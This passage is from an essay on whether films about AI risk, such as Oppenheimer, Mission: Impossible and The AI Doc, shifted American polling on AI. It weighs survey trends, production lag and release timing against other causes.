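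Polls are even less frequent. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys on AI are rare, and that most cover a single point in time. The table compares three that repeat their questions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the danger. The group asked 300 Americans each time to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, and counted those who mentioned AI without prompting.

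| Percentage of Americans | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | 40 | | 31 | 39 |
| Name AI as a likely cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 34 |

The rise from 38 to 52 percent may not show that the films of July 2023 frightened people, because the period between the two surveys also included ChatGPT's first eight months and all the warnings of that spring. The earlier figure dates from December 2022, according to ABA Journal's *More Americans are concerned about AI's role in daily life*. Interviews for the later one began ten days after *Oppenheimer* opened, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

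The extinction question allows a more useful before-and-after comparison. Awareness rose by five points in the four months to April 2023, before either film, and by three in the following year, which included both films and *Oppenheimer*'s Oscars. With 300 people in each survey, either change could be chance. The rise from 24 to 34 percent is harder to dismiss as chance. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of rogue AI incidents caused it, and the survey apparently came before *The AI Doc* reached Netflix.

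General concern has hardly changed since 2023, so the later films had no visible effect on it. Between 2023 and 2026, though, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. Jobs are a more likely reason than films for young people's worry. Of this group, 73 percent now expect AI to reduce employment, up from 61 percent in 2024.

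Americans were growing more pessimistic about AI before *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which an AI seizes the world's nuclear weapons, opened in 2025. The share expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 to 40 percent between December and March, before the film's release, and reached 47 percent by June. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37 percent in March to 43 percent in late June. The film opened between those two polls, but the increase may partly reflect the earlier trend.

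People also turn to films because AI is in the news. Parrot Analytics, which estimates demand for films and series, found that demand for *2001: A Space Odyssey* rose by 64.4 percent in the four months after ChatGPT came out, and that demand for *Terminator: Dark Fate*, a 2019 sequel, rose by more than 50 percent. Neither film had a new release that could explain the increases.

### Production lag

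A feature film usually takes two years or more from commission to release, so it can reflect one wave of attention and meet another by chance. The delay was long in three of the cases:

- *Dead Reckoning*: Christopher McQuarrie announced in January 2019 that he would direct the next two *Mission: Impossible* films. It opened four and a half years later, after the pandemic had delayed it.
- *Oppenheimer*: Universal took on the film in September 2021, 22 months before it opened, when Nolan was already at work on it.
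- *The AI Doc*: Roher's film took about three years, which puts its beginnings around the peak of 2023. It reached Netflix during the peak of 2026.

A film may open near a peak of attention by chance. Suppose attention to AI risk peaks twice a year, and a release counts as "near" a peak if it falls within six weeks before or after it. Those windows cover 24 weeks of the year, so almost half of all films would open near a peak even if release dates were unrelated to attention.

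By contrast, when a quick production such as *AI Gone Wild* appears near a peak of attention, the peak is very probably the reason for the film.

### Campaigns, series and the people who cite them

Advocates choose release dates to suit their campaigns. The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* for a meeting in Geneva, and the Center for Humane Technology called the Netflix release of *The AI Doc* a chance to "accelerate public understanding of AI". When a campaign times a film to an event, attention would probably have risen around that date anyway, so the film's own effect is harder to isolate. That effect is easier to isolate when a studio picks a summer weekend to sell tickets, provided nothing else draws attention to AI that week.

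Advocacy films promote a specific action, so researchers can check whether people took it. In *Documentary films can increase nationwide interest in plant-based food*, Thomas, Mathur and Hope examined popular films that promote plant-based diets. Google searches for the films accounted for 73 percent of the variation in searches for plant-based food, but had no association with how much meat or plant-based food people ate. The results for *Barbie* and *Finding Dory* were similar, in that curiosity rose without a corresponding change in behaviour.

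Series are harder to test than films unless a season has a clear starting date and a distinctive subject. The third season of *The White Lotus* had both. One of its characters keeps taking lorazepam, so *Internet Searches for Lorazepam Following the Release of The White Lotus* (Yang, Satybaldiyeva and colleagues, 2025) could compare searches for that drug with searches for similar ones. *Person of Interest* is harder to test because its story about AI developed gradually over five seasons.

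The right measure also depends on whose behaviour a film is supposed to have changed. *Transcendence* had few viewers but mattered to a handful of scientists and editors, so its effect should appear in news stories. *Oppenheimer* reached enough people that it might also have affected online searches and poll results.
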